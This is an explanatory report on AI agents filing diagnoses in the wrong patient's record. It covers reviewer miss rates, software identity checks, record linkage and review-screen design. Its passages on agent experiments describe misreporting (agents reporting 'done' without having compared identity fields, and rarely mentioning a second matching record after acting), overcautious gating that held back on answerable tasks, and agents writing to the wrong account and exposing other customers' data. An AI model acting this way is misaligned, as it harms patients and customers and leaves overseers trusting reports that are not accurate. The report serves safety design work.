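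Even a calibrated confidence figure could fail to distinguish wrong-record entries from correct ones. Suppose one visit in 200 has an identity conflict, and the agent files all of those visits in the wrong record and all others correctly. If the screen showed 99.5% next to every entry, the figure would be perfectly calibrated, but Keller's entry would have the same 99.5% as the rest.

### What "done" leaves out

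An agent usually reports that it is done because the storage tool returned a success message. That message confirms that the software changed a record, but it would be the same whether the record belonged to Keller or to Osei, unless the tool compares identity fields.

The report also looks the same whether the agent compared the fields and found that they matched or never compared them. Readers will tend to assume that it compared them, but in *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, GPT-4.1 never caught a wrong digit.

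Asking the agent to express doubt doesn't solve this. If the agent never compared the numbers, the conflict can't affect its wording, and any hedge it adds will be as unrelated to the error as the random hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. An agent that does detect a problem may still not mention it, as happened in the pilot by Roy and colleagues when the models gave up a correct answer without mentioning the disagreement.

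It would be more useful to report separately whether the fields matched, conflicted or went unchecked. The software that compares the fields should supply this status, not the model.

### Whether to show uncertainty at all

Xu argues in the Columbia article that a good health AI should sometimes be able to tell people, "You should not rely heavily on this answer". The experiments give this some support. Readers respond to such wording, and in the study by Kim and colleagues it improved readers' decisions. When a model gives its usual explanations without such wording, readers tend to overestimate it.

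But many people still go along with a hedged answer. In the first-person group, participants gave the same answer as the AI on 73.4% of the hedged questions, although the AI was right on only half of the questions overall. Some of this agreement was coincidence, because people who never saw the AI's answers matched them 58.4% of the time. The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which would be a drawback if the system were usually right.

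Distrust is a particular risk with identity conflicts because they are rare. Suppose again that one visit in 200 has a conflict, and that the agent expresses doubt about 90% of those visits and 5% of the rest. In 2,000 visits, it would raise 9 justified doubts and about 100 unjustified ones. A reviewer who followed up every doubt would find no conflict in about 11 out of 12 cases, and might reasonably stop looking. If the agent doubted only 0.5% of the visits without a conflict, nearly half of its doubts would be justified. The rate of false doubts probably matters more than how the agent phrases them.

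A hospital can reasonably show a confidence figure for the code if it has compared that figure with the tool's accuracy on its own records and labels it as applying only to the code. For the patient's identity, stating a specific discrepancy is probably better than giving a percentage or a hedge. If the message is "I'm not sure this is the right record", the physician still has to work out what is wrong, whereas "4071856 is Daniel Osei's number" gives them something to look up. None of these experiments tested such messages on patient identity, but if hedges help mainly by sending people to another source, it makes sense to name that source.

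## Estimate how many wrong-record errors get past both agent and reviewer

To estimate how many entries will end up in the wrong record, a hospital needs to know the reviewer's miss rate, how many writes the agent makes, how often the identity fields conflict, and how many of those conflicts the agent flags.

### A formula and a worked sum

Let *N* be the number of writes and *q* the share in which the record number belongs to a different patient. Let *d* be the chance that the agent flags such a conflict, and *m* the chance that the reviewer misses it given that the agent did not flag it. Then

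errors that take effect = *N* × *q* × (1 − *d*) × *m*.

Assume that 0.5% of an agent's 10,000 writes, or 50, have a conflict. If the agent flags 17.4% of them, as GPT-4.1 did with swapped headers, about 41 reach the reviewer unflagged. About 1 of those gets through if reviewers miss 3%, or about 17 if they miss 41%.

The two miss rates come from Skitka's flight simulation, where students missed an average of 0.18 of 6 events without an aid and 2.44 of 6 (41%) when the aid stayed silent. The calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't forecast any hospital's rate. In the simulation, something needed a response about every 40 seconds, while a reviewer would meet a conflict once in 200 writes. Skitka also counted any button press, even of the wrong button, as noticing the event, so the 41% covers only events to which students didn't respond at all.

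The agent in the Keller case reports that the codes went to her record, which is closer to the aid giving a wrong instruction than to it staying silent. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions about 65% of the time. The table shows how many errors take effect in 10,000 writes at each of these miss rates. The 90% flag rate is invented.

| Conflicts the agent flags | Unflagged conflicts | Reviewers miss 3% | Reviewers miss 41% | Reviewers miss 65% |
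| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, like GPT-4.1 with a wrong digit | 50 | 1.5 | 20 | 33 |
| 17.4% | 41 | 1.2 | 17 | 27 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |

The conflict rate *q* should exclude mismatched numbers that are only duplicate records for the same person, or the estimate will be far too high. The formula also assumes that a flagged conflict never causes harm. In the example, the agent flags about 9 conflicts. If reviewers dismiss a quarter of them as duplicates, about 2 more errors take effect.

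### Why the two failures go together

The rate at which reviewers miss conflicts in general is the right figure for *m* only if the agent and the reviewer fail independently, and there are two reasons to think they don't.

The same conflicts are hard for both the agent and the reviewer. A single wrong digit is easy to overlook, while another patient's name in a header is easier to notice. Suppose the 50 conflicts are split equally between these two kinds, with the invented rates below.

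| | Wrong digit | Swapped header |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicts | 25 | 25 |
| Agent flags | 0% | 80% |
| Reviewer misses | 50% | 10% |
| Errors that get past both | 12.5 | 0.5 |

Overall, the agent fails to flag 60% of the conflicts and the reviewer misses 30%. Multiplying the averages gives 50 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 9 errors, but the table gives 13. In general,

P(both miss) = P(agent misses) × P(reviewer misses) + covariance,

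where the covariance is positive if the two tend to fail on the same cases. Here it is 0.08, so the probability that both miss a conflict is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26.

If the agent had flagged nothing, the reviewer would have let 15 errors through. An agent that flags 40% of all conflicts removes only 2 of those 15, because the reviewer would have caught most of the flagged conflicts anyway.

The other reason is that people assume there is no conflict when the agent doesn't flag one. If that made the reviewer miss a fifth more of each kind of conflict, 15.6 errors would get through, slightly more than with no flags.

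Skitka's figures suggest that the effect can be much larger than a fifth. Write *m*₀ for the reviewer's miss rate when there is no agent to rely on. Flags reduce the total only if (1 − *d*) × *m* is less than *m*₀, which means that

*d* > 1 − *m*₀/*m*.

With her two miss rates, and assuming the reviewer acts on every flag, the agent would have to flag more than about 93% of conflicts for its flags to prevent more errors than reliance on them causes. The students' aid announced 94% of events, just above that threshold. People might rely less on an agent that misses more conflicts, but only if they knew about the misses.

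This estimate combines separate studies of agents and reviewers, so the link between them is an inference. *Clinical Agents Don't Care* tested agents without a human reviewer, and the clinical experiments on wrong advice involved no conflicting identity fields. A direct experiment would give clinicians agent output containing identity conflicts and count how many they catch. Even a small experiment with 20 unflagged conflicts would be useful, because reviewers who miss 3% would miss about one at most, while reviewers who miss 41% would miss about eight.

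### Where a wrong entry goes next

Once the write takes effect, the code for atrial fibrillation is in Daniel Osei's record, under his own name, date of birth and number. Those fields all agree, so checking them won't reveal the error. The only evidence of it is in the header of Keller's visit, so a later check has to trace each entry back to the visit it came from.

Meanwhile, other people and programs use the entry. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a commentary on software that drafts clinical notes, points out that once a note is signed, another clinician can read it, a later note can copy it, a referral can summarize it, and billing codes, registries and other AI tools can draw on it. The commentary presents no measurements, but its argument applies directly to a wrong-record error. For example, an agent preparing Osei's next medication review might suggest an anticoagulant,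 and a physician would find a diagnosis in his record that supports it.

Each copy also looks like another source. If every later reader had a 5% chance of questioning the diagnosis, there would be a 60% chance that none of the first ten would question it. The real chance of a reader questioning it probably falls over time, because a diagnosis that appears in three notes seems better established than one that appears once.

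Later models may not offer much protection either. Gorenshtein and colleagues cite work by Omar and colleagues, who put fabricated details into clinical vignettes and found hallucination rates of 50% to 82%. Changing the prompt did not eliminate the hallucinations. A misfiled diagnosis is probably harder to spot than a fabricated detail, because it is a real condition with a valid code.

Keller's record, by contrast, is missing information. Sorin and Klang point out that omissions are hard to detect because a note doesn't show what is missing from it, so the next physician to open her record sees nothing to question. Because each error can affect two patients, the 17 errors in the worked sum could affect 34, and half of those patients' records would contain no wrong entry.

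### Reports from hospitals and clinics

The closest thing to a documented case is in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026). Shah, Hines and colleagues describe Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to visits and turns them into chart updates such as diagnoses and medication orders. Several of them work for its maker, Canvas Medical. From September to December 2025, clinicians using the agent with real patients submitted 107 comments on it. Shah and colleagues explain how the team sorted these comments, and give "Cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as their example of a complex technical issue. That phrase doesn't establish whether another patient's data reached a chart, or whether a clinician approved it.

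The company's main quality test probably couldn't have revealed the problem, because each of its 823 cases contains only one patient's transcript, note and history. The median score rose from 84% to about 95% over seven versions, but it doesn't measure whether the agent mixes patients up.

A more common complaint is that software attributes one person's history to another person in the room. One clinician reported that Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's. Eight of the 107 comments were about such errors, which became rarer after the team rewrote a prompt and changed the speech recognition provider.

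Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, found similar complaints in a large US hospital system. Of the 390 comments left after filtering out those unrelated to safety, 37 (9.5%) were about misattributed statements, confusion over who was present, or incorrect past diagnoses. These figures are not error rates, because clinicians commented on fewer than 1% of the 50,123 visits the software documented, and 415 of the 470 physicians never commented. As Dai and colleagues note, a physician may correct an error without reporting it.

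An error can take effect even after a reviewer notices it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes an incident in London in which a healthy man in his twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening. He had recently been to hospital with tonsillitis, but an AI-generated summary in his record listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina. A health service representative said that a staff member had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, then got distracted and saved the original version. The error came to light when a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test.

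This was probably not a wrong-record error. The summary named a "Health Hospital" in "Health City", so the software seems to have invented the content or taken it from a template. But a misfiled diagnosis could follow the same sequence, so *m* has to include conflicts that the reviewer notices but fails to stop.

The man found out because the false entry led to a letter. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, has warned that patients are often the ones who notice such mistakes. Osei might notice an unfamiliar heart condition if he read his record, but Keller would have to notice that her heart condition was missing from hers. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has since opened an investigation into this kind of software, announced in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology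 in hospitals*.

None of these reports confirms a case in which an agent wrote to the wrong patient's record and a clinician approved it, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which analyzes incident reports from Pennsylvania's hospitals, found very few that described AI as a cause. In most of the reports it sampled, AI had helped prevent or detect a problem. It warns that AI-related events may be underdetected because staff may not know that a program uses AI, may not mention it in the report, or may recognize a bad recommendation only much later. Wrong-record errors are especially easy to misreport because a stray diagnosis in Osei's record looks like an ordinary filing mistake to whoever finds it.

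### How often people choose the wrong patient

Seventeen wrong-record errors in 10,000 writes would be an improvement if staff who entered the same data by hand made thirty. An agent with a mediocre reviewer can be safer than manual entry, just as the students in Skitka's study did better overall with an imperfect aid than without one.

Human review can also be very effective when reviewers put work into it. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But in simulations it cites, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, while the physician in the Keller case has a few seconds.

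*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) provides a human baseline. The researchers searched the logs of a large health system for cases where a clinician places an order, cancels it soon afterwards, then places it for a different patient. Interviews with clinicians in earlier work had confirmed that this pattern is a valid sign of a wrong-patient order. In 2018 it occurred 11,537 times in 21,401,986 orders, or about 5.4 times per 10,000.

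This figure counts only errors that clinicians caught themselves, so it can't be compared directly with the 1 or 17 errors that take effect in the worked sum. If clinicians catch a share *c* of their wrong-patient orders in this way, the number they don't catch per 10,000 is

5.4 × (1 − *c*)/*c*.

Manual entry leaves 0.6 errors uncaught if clinicians catch 90% of their own (*c* = 90%), and 5.4 if they catch 50%. An agent and reviewer who miss 1.2 errors would let fewer through than manual entry if clinicians catch fewer than about 81% of their own. If the agent and reviewer miss 17, that threshold falls to about 24%.

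These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed conflict rate. If 0.05% of writes had a conflict instead of 0.5%, the 17 errors would become 1.7, and the second threshold would rise from 24% to 76%. The comparison also involves different tasks, placing orders and copying codes. A clinician placing an order may pick the wrong name from a list, which an agent might never do. An agent copying codes may trust a wrong number in a header, and so might a clerk doing the same job. A fair baseline would be the error rate of staff who file the same codes from the same headers.

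A hospital that already uses this measure shouldn't rely on it to monitor an agent. The search excludes orders that computers create, which may include the agent's. Even if the hospital included them, the method finds an error only when the same clinician cancels the order and places it again for someone else. An agent that doesn't detect the conflict won't cancel the order, so the count of wrong-patient orders could fall after the hospital introduces the agent even if more entries go to the wrong record.

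## Check identity in software before a person sees the output

A software identity check compares two record numbers the same way on the first write of the day and on the ten-thousandth. If it stops a conflicting write before the agent's report reaches the reviewer, the outcome no longer depends on whether the reviewer looked at the digits. The comparison is easy to program, but it is harder to decide which fields to compare, where to get them, and how to handle the many mismatches that turn out to be harmless.

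### The procedure

The check runs between the agent's request to write and the write itself.

1. Take the patient's identity from the order or the session that started the work, not from free text or anything the model wrote.
2. Fetch the patient's record by its unique number. If there is only a name to go on, use a search that reports every match.
3. Compare the identity fields in that record, one by one, with those in the document the agent is working from.
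4. Pass the write if the fields agree and stop it if they conflict. If a field is blank or several patients fit, ask a person.
5. Let the code insert the record number into the write, so that the model can't choose or change it.
6. Log the values compared, the source of each, and the result.

Registration staff checked Maria Keller in, so the session already holds her number, 4071836. The software fetches her record and compares it with the header of the visit note. The name and date of birth match but the number doesn't, so the software blocks the write.

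The fifth step alone would have put Keller's diagnosis in the right record. The storage tool would accept only a diagnosis code from the model, and the software would add the session's record number, 4071836, regardless of the header. But if a clerk had checked Keller in as Daniel Osei, the session would have held Osei's number and all her diagnoses would have gone to his record. Only the comparison with the note could have revealed the mistake.

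When an agent works through old documents that have no session, the software can open the record that the header's number leads to and compare the other fields. Osei's name and date of birth conflict with Keller's, so the software blocks this write too. The comparison has to leave out the number, because a record looked up by number will always match on it.

The second step can fail without anyone noticing. Zhao and colleagues surveyed lookup tools and found 85, from toolkits and servers, that cut off their results without indicating that more existed. For 73 of these, the underlying service did indicate this, but the tool's code dropped the information. A hospital should therefore test the tool that the agent calls, even if the record system behind it reports every match.

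The iAgree research platform shows how software can obtain a patient's identity details without relying on typed text. *Development of the authentication and authorization processes for the iAgree portal* (Soohoo, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform links one person's records at several health systems. The patient signs in to each hospital's own portal, and iAgree retrieves the name, date of birth, sex and contact details through a standard interface. It also sends a passcode to the telephone number in the patient's record. If the details from two hospitals don't match, a study coordinator resolves the mismatch. The developers have tried this only with test patients at three health systems, and without an AI agent, so the results show that the method is feasible but provide little evidence about error rates.

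### Exact matching

Exact matching, also called deterministic matching, treats two records as belonging to the same patient only if the chosen fields are identical. It is simple to audit, but it misses many true matches. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which two files list the same four people. Matching on first and last name finds only one of them, because of differences such as "Steele" and "Steel" or a missing hyphen.

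Cleaning the data before comparing it helps. Software can ignore capitals and punctuation, remove titles, and put all dates in one format. But some cleaning that suits research is too lenient when software is about to write to a patient's record. For example, Sayers and colleagues suggest also looking for dates with the day and month swapped. If one source has 3 April and the other has 4 March, someone may have swapped the day and month, or there may be two patients. The check should flag such a pair for a person to review instead of correcting it silently.

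iAgree's matching is exact with a small allowance for spelling. It combines the name, date of birth and sex with a telephone number or email address, scrambles the combination into a code, and looks for an identical code from another hospital. Two of its four combinations use Soundex, which gives similar-sounding names the same value. All four include the full date of birth, so one wrong digit there prevents a match and sends the patient to the coordinator.

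*Securizing data linkage in french public statistics* distinguishes duplicates, which leave one patient's records apart, from collisions, which join the records of two people. Research can often tolerate a few collisions among a million records. Duplicates are safer for an agent about to write to a patient's record, because each collision is a potential wrong-record error.

### Probabilistic matching

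Probabilistic matching allows for errors by weighing the fields against each other. Most versions follow a theory that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. For each field, let *m* be the probability that two records agree on it if they belong to the same patient, and *u* the probability that they agree if they belong to different patients. Agreement on the field adds

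log₂(*m*/*u*)

to a total score, and disagreement adds

log₂[(1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)],

which is normally negative. Each additional point doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of one patient. The software links pairs above an upper threshold, rejects pairs below a lower one, and leaves the pairs in between to a person.

The probabilities have to come from data. For hospital records of children in intensive care, *Linkage, Evaluation and Analysis of National Electronic Healthcare Data* started from pairs of records that agreed on NHS number or hospital number, assumed they were true matches, and measured how often their other fields agreed. It also gave rare names more weight than common ones. What counts as agreement is a choice. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage* explains that a linkage might count two years of birth as agreeing if they are no more than a year apart.

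Suppose software compares the header of Keller's visit with her own record, using the invented rates below.

| Field | Same patient agrees (*m*) | Different patients agree (*u*) | Result | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surname | 97% | 1% | Agrees | +6.6 |
| Date of birth | 97% | 0.01% | Agrees | +13.2 |
| MRN | 99% | Almost 0% | Disagrees | −6.6 |
| Total | | | | +13.2 |

If the upper threshold is 10, the pair passes. The total corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 9,400, so the software reports a confident match even though the record numbers differ.

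The match is correct, because the header does describe Keller. But the score only estimates whether two sets of details belong to one person, and the storage tool selects the record by the number in the header. An agent that treats the score as permission to write to that number will put Keller's diagnosis in Osei's record.

The same total can also be wrong. Twins usually share a surname and a date of birth and have different record numbers, so they would also score 13.2 on these three fields. The formula adds the weights as if the fields were independent, which they aren't for twins. Sayers and colleagues acknowledge that real data often violate this assumption. Unrelated patients can also match by chance. At the rates in the table, a search of a million records for one surname and date of birth would find about one.

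### A stop rule for conflicts

A larger penalty for a different MRN would fix this, but the data may not justify one, because the penalty depends on how often one patient has two numbers. It falls from 6.6 at the 1% assumed in the table to 5.3 at the 2.6% found among otherwise matching inpatient and outpatient records. Hospitals with more duplicate records would therefore have more lenient checks.

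Giving partial credit for similar values makes things worse. One method described by Sayers and colleagues measures similarity by counting the character changes needed to turn one value into the other, relative to the length of the longer value. By this measure, "Steele" and "Steel" are 83% similar. That is useful for comparing surnames, but the 86% similarity between Keller's and Osei's record numbers is meaningless.

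The check therefore needs a separate stop rule that no total can override. If two sources give different record numbers, and the hospital's patient index doesn't list both under the same person, the software stops the write. It should also stop the write if the dates of birth differ. A different surname is weaker evidence of a conflict, so the software could first look for a former name in the index and ask a person if it finds none.

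A blank field should not count as agreement or as a conflict. Linkage studies sometimes simplify this. For example, *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources* treated missing values as disagreement. An identity check that did the same would not distinguish a patient whose date of birth is unknown from one whose date of birth is wrong, and staff need to handle those cases differently.

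After a stop, registration staff can use the scores to decide which pairs to check first. A pair that agrees on everything except the number is more likely to be a duplicate than a pair that agrees only on the surname.

### What a check digit can catch

A check digit is an extra digit calculated from the others in a number, such as an NHS number. It lets software detect many mistyped numbers without looking them up. In a common scheme, the software multiplies each digit by a weight, adds the results and checks that the total is a multiple of 11.

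Take a seven-digit number with weights from 7 down to 1. The first six digits of Keller's number give

7×4 + 6×0 + 5×7 + 4×1 + 3×8 + 2×3 = 97.

The next multiple of 11 is 99, so the last digit would be 2, and the hospital would have issued her the number 4071832. If someone types a 5 instead of the 3, the sum becomes 103 and the software rejects the number.

This works for every single wrong digit. An error of *d* in a digit with weight *w* changes the sum by *w* × *d*. Since *w* is at most 7 and *d* at most 9, and 11 is prime, that change is never a multiple of 11. Swapping two different digits always breaks the rule as well, for a similar reason. (Sometimes the last digit would have to be 10, and the hospital simply doesn't issue that number.)

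So no two valid numbers can differ in only one digit. A hospital that used this scheme could not have issued both Keller's and Osei's numbers, and the wrong number in her header would not have opened any patient's record. If the numbers had check digits, a few lines of arithmetic would catch every wrong digit of the kind that GPT-4.1 always missed.

A check digit can't detect a valid number that belongs to another patient. If the whole header is Osei's, or a clerk picks him from a list, the number will pass. About one in 11 random numbers would also pass. A check digit is therefore a simple filter for typing errors, and the comparison with the patient's record is still necessary.

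### Two customers with the same name

The most direct evidence on lookup design comes from outside medicine. In tau-bench, a standard test for agents, a simulated customer contacts an online shop to return goods or change an order. One of the shop's tools looks up customers by name and zip code and returns the first match. This normally does no harm, because no two customers in the test have the same name and zip code.

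Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks. The 13 earlier agents tested wrote to the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations when the added customer came first in the shop's data, and in none when that customer came second. Two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol, did little better, making 18 wrong-account writes in 80 conversations when the added customer came first.

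The researchers then changed the lookup. The table gives percentages of conversations for the earlier agents when the simulated customer knew their street address.

| Lookup | Wrote to the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only one customer with that name and zip code | – | – | 66.0 |
| First match only, wrong customer first | 25.8 | 92.0 | 11.8 |
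| First match only, average of both orders | 12.9 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| Every match, average of both orders | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
| Every match with the street partly masked, average of both orders | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| No account until the customer's street matches one | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |

Listing every match cut writes to the wrong account by about two thirds, but agents often read both accounts to tell them apart and then repeated the other customer's details. Masking the house number reduced this, but in nearly two thirds of the conversations where it could happen, agents still named the other customer's street when asking which address was right.

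The last lookup in the table checks the street on the server. If two customers match, it returns an error requiring a street address, and it gives the agent an account only after the customer supplies a matching street. The agent never receives the other account, so the zeros follow from the design when the customer is honest. The completion rate, which the design doesn't guarantee, was as high as when only one customer existed. Zhao and colleagues did not test customers who didn't know their street or lied about it, and they note that the check doesn't replace a login.

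A hospital could copy this for patients. When a name search finds two Maria Kellers, the tool would return no record number until someone enters a date of birth that matches only one of them. The field has to differ between the candidates, so newborn twins would need a different one, such as birth order.

Text warnings reduced errors much less than listing every match did. When customers had only the original instructions, the 13 agents made 262 wrong-account writes in 1,131 conversations with the first-match lookup. A note that other customers might match reduced this to 237, and a line in the system prompt telling agents to ask if several records fit reduced it to 240. Listing every match reduced it to 86.

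That prompt line had done much better in the reservation tasks (from 54% to 9% with a counted second record), though it also stopped many correct actions. The agents that used it selectively seem to have done so by looking further, since six of the seven opened the second record in at least 65% of runs. With the line, Llama 4 Maverick acted in none of the 52 runs where it opened that record and in 24 of the 28 where it didn't. In the shop, the lookup returned only the first match, so the agents had no other record to open.

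For its insurance forms, *Hard to Halt* instead recommends a modular system of several agents with human supervision. That may help with judgements about eligibility, but another agent reading the same header would add no information about the patient's identity, and comparing two numbers doesn't require a model.

### When to hold back, and what it costs

Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act only if each assumption behind the action, such as that only one patient fits the name, meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it is true, someone has answered a question about it, or the agent discloses the doubt while someone can still undo the action.

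When the researchers gave 13 earlier agents an action that could be reversed, several acted more often, and most rarely mentioned the second record afterwards. Hospitals may still want to rely on disclosure, because software can hold a write for an hour before making it final. If they do, the software should send the disclosure rather than the agent.

Asking about the account does not always prevent a wrong-account write. With the lookup that listed every match, the earlier agents made 67 of their 86 wrong-account writes after they had questioned the account. In 36 of those 67, the simulated customer had confirmed the agent's choice. A question like "Is 4071856 the right number?" invites the same response. It is safer to ask for the date of birth without showing it and let the software compare the answer with the record.

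The person also has to be able to answer. In one variation, Zhao and colleagues combined the note about possible other matches with a policy that such a lookup doesn't identify the customer until the customer supplies something unique to one account, such as an email address. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol then made no writes at all, so none went to the wrong account. When only one customer existed, the note and policy cut the tasks they completed from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80. The customers had no email address to give, and the shop had no way to verify a street. The earlier agents followed the policy less strictly and still completed 52% of the tasks with only one customer, down from 66%.

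*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) measured the downside of having an agent hold back in simulated office work, such as emailing a colleague or moving a meeting. Its gate scores every possible target of an action and lets the agent go ahead only if the top score is above a threshold and far enough ahead of the runner-up. With a threshold of 0.8 and a required lead of 0.2, for example, if two Maria Kellers scored 0.95 and 0.90, the agent would ask which one was meant.

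Across 60 tasks and five models, agents without the gate acted on the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs and completed 74% to 75% of tasks. With the gate, they never acted on the wrong target but completed only 31.7% of tasks. With a stricter version, which also required a record of the evidence for each choice, they completed 26.0%. Compared with agents that acted directly, agents with the basic gate took about 1.6 fewer correct actions for every wrong action the gate prevented.

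This comparison favors the gate because the agents without it were not allowed to ask, even when a task could not be resolved any other way. Babu and Indukuri may also understate the gate's drawbacks. They report no unnecessary questions, but they count only questions about tasks with a single plausible target. Their figures imply that the gate held back in about 68% of runs, while only about 8% of runs had no recoverable answer. In the other runs where it held back, about 60% of the total, the information was available but the agent didn't use it.

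The gate also relied on prompts telling the model to compare candidates, so it still depended on the model's estimate of its own certainty. A fixed comparison of record numbers should hold back far less often, because most visits have a number that either matches or doesn't. The test is better evidence about vague requests like "email Alex" than about hospital identifiers. Neither the test nor the shop experiment used patient records.

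### How many stops are real

Even a good identity check will mostly stop writes that have no conflict, because real conflicts are rare. Assume again that 50 of 10,000 writes have a conflict, and that the check catches all 50. If it also wrongly stops 2% of the other 9,950, that adds 199 false stops, so only 50 of the 249 stops, or about one in five, are real conflicts.

In general, if a share *q* of writes has a conflict, the check catches a share *d* of those, and it wrongly stops a share *f* of the rest, then

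share of stops that are real = *qd* / [*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*].

| Clean writes wrongly stopped | False stops | Share of stops that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 199 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 83% |

The 2% is invented, but it is close to the 2.6% mismatch rate for MRNs. Checking dates of birth would add fewer false stops, about 49 in 10,000 writes if they differed as often as in the two linked British databases (0.492%). The result also depends on the conflict rate. If only 5 of the 10,000 writes had a conflict and the false-stop rate were 2%, about one stop in 41 would be a real conflict.

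Whether 249 stops are too many depends on who handles them. At three minutes each, they would take about 12 hours. Reviewers would need about 14 hours to compare the numbers on every write at five seconds each, so the software check saves little time at a false-stop rate of 2%. But one in five of the items staff examine would have a real conflict, compared with one in 200 when they examine everything, and people who find a problem several times a week have a reason to keep looking.

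False stops should also become less frequent if staff fix their causes. Once registration staff confirm that two numbers belong to one patient and link them in the index, the software no longer has to stop writes for that pair. If a clinician clicks past the stop instead, the same duplicate will cause another one at the patient's next visit. Stops should therefore go to people who can correct the index, and clinicians should have a way to reach them quickly when an entry is urgent.

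A hospital can measure its false-stop rate before it turns the check on by running the comparison on a month of past writes and having registration staff review a sample of the mismatches. If nearly all of them are old duplicate records, the hospital should link those records first. Loosening the stop rule would also reduce the number of stops, but it would let the agent write Keller's diagnosis to Osei's record.

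## Design the review screen so that the person checks identity

Someone still has to resolve the writes that a software identity check stops, and clinicians may have to approve writes when a field is blank or the hospital has no check. The design of the review screen can affect how likely they are to compare the identity fields.

The closest evidence comes from studies of wrong-patient orders, in which a clinician requests the right drug or test in the wrong patient's record. Researchers have tested whether several screen designs reduce these errors in working hospitals.

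### How researchers count wrong-patient orders

Staff rarely report wrong-patient orders. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports once suggested that the average hospital had nine a year. The retract-and-reorder measure, the log search that Spector and colleagues used, finds far more. It counts orders that a clinician cancels within 10 minutes and then places for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

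In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013), Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues tested the measure on 223 such events and confirmed 170 (76.2%) as wrong-patient orders. The rest were false positives. Spector and colleagues describe one kind, in which a clinician cancels a duplicate order and then happens to place the same order for another patient. Using the measure, Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University puts this at 58 per 100,000 orders and reports that one in six clinicians made the error at least once.

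A lower count is good evidence that a new screen works, but not proof, because the measure counts only errors that clinicians catch themselves. The screen could also lower the count by making clinicians less likely to notice their errors. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, found little data on how clinicians catch their own errors, but physicians in one study said they usually did so when they reviewed an order after signing it. Someone who has just confirmed the patient's identity might skip that review.

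### One click or a typed answer

Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions, each a series of orders that one clinician placed for one patient. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age, and dismissed it with one click. Another group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. A control group ordered without the alert or the typing step.

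The alert reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), and typing reduced them by 40% (0.60, 0.50 to 0.71).

The effect on real errors may have been larger, because about 24 of every 100 events are false positives, which an identity step would not be expected to prevent. If typing cuts 100 events to 60 and those 24 remain, real errors fall from 76 to 36, or by 53%. The same calculation gives a 21% reduction for the alert.

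Typing the patient's initials requires the clinician to think about which patient they mean, whereas they can dismiss an alert without reading it. Typing also takes longer, so some of its benefit may come from the pause. In a study by Green and colleagues at five New York emergency departments, prescribers had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. NEJM Journal Watch reports that wrong-patient orders fell 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the delay.

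*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a pilot at a Bronx hospital in which clinicians had to type the patient's initials and year of birth to place an order. Clinicians who answered wrongly could try again, in case they had mistyped, but a second wrong answer blocked the order. Events in the emergency department fell from 6.125 a week to 4, or 35%. Over the eight-week pilot, that is about 32 events instead of 49, so chance could account for some of the difference.

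Garrod and colleagues mention clinicians who said that a typing step made them notice a wrong selection before its alert appeared. The step may therefore work partly by making people look at their selection, with the software's comparison as a backup.

These results apply best to a reviewer who knows the patient. According to Spector and colleagues, clinicians interviewed soon after wrong-patient orders attributed 80.6% of them to interruptions and only 10.6% to clicking a neighbouring name on a list. An interrupted clinician still has a patient in mind, and typing that patient's details exposes the mismatch with the open record. The physician who treated Maria Keller likewise has her in mind when reviewing an agent's write, but a colleague clearing a queue of strangers' visits would probably copy the initials from the agent's message. Where possible, hospitals should send approvals to the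 clinician who saw the patient.

The software also has to compare the typed details with the record the agent would change. In the Keller case, even initials copied from the agent's message would then expose the error, because "MK" doesn't match Daniel Osei. But if the whole header had been Osei's, the message would have named Osei and the copied initials would have passed. Hospitals have a similar problem with wristband barcodes. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, note that staff can pass the check by scanning a copy of the wristband away from the patient's bed.

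### Photographs and more distinctive names

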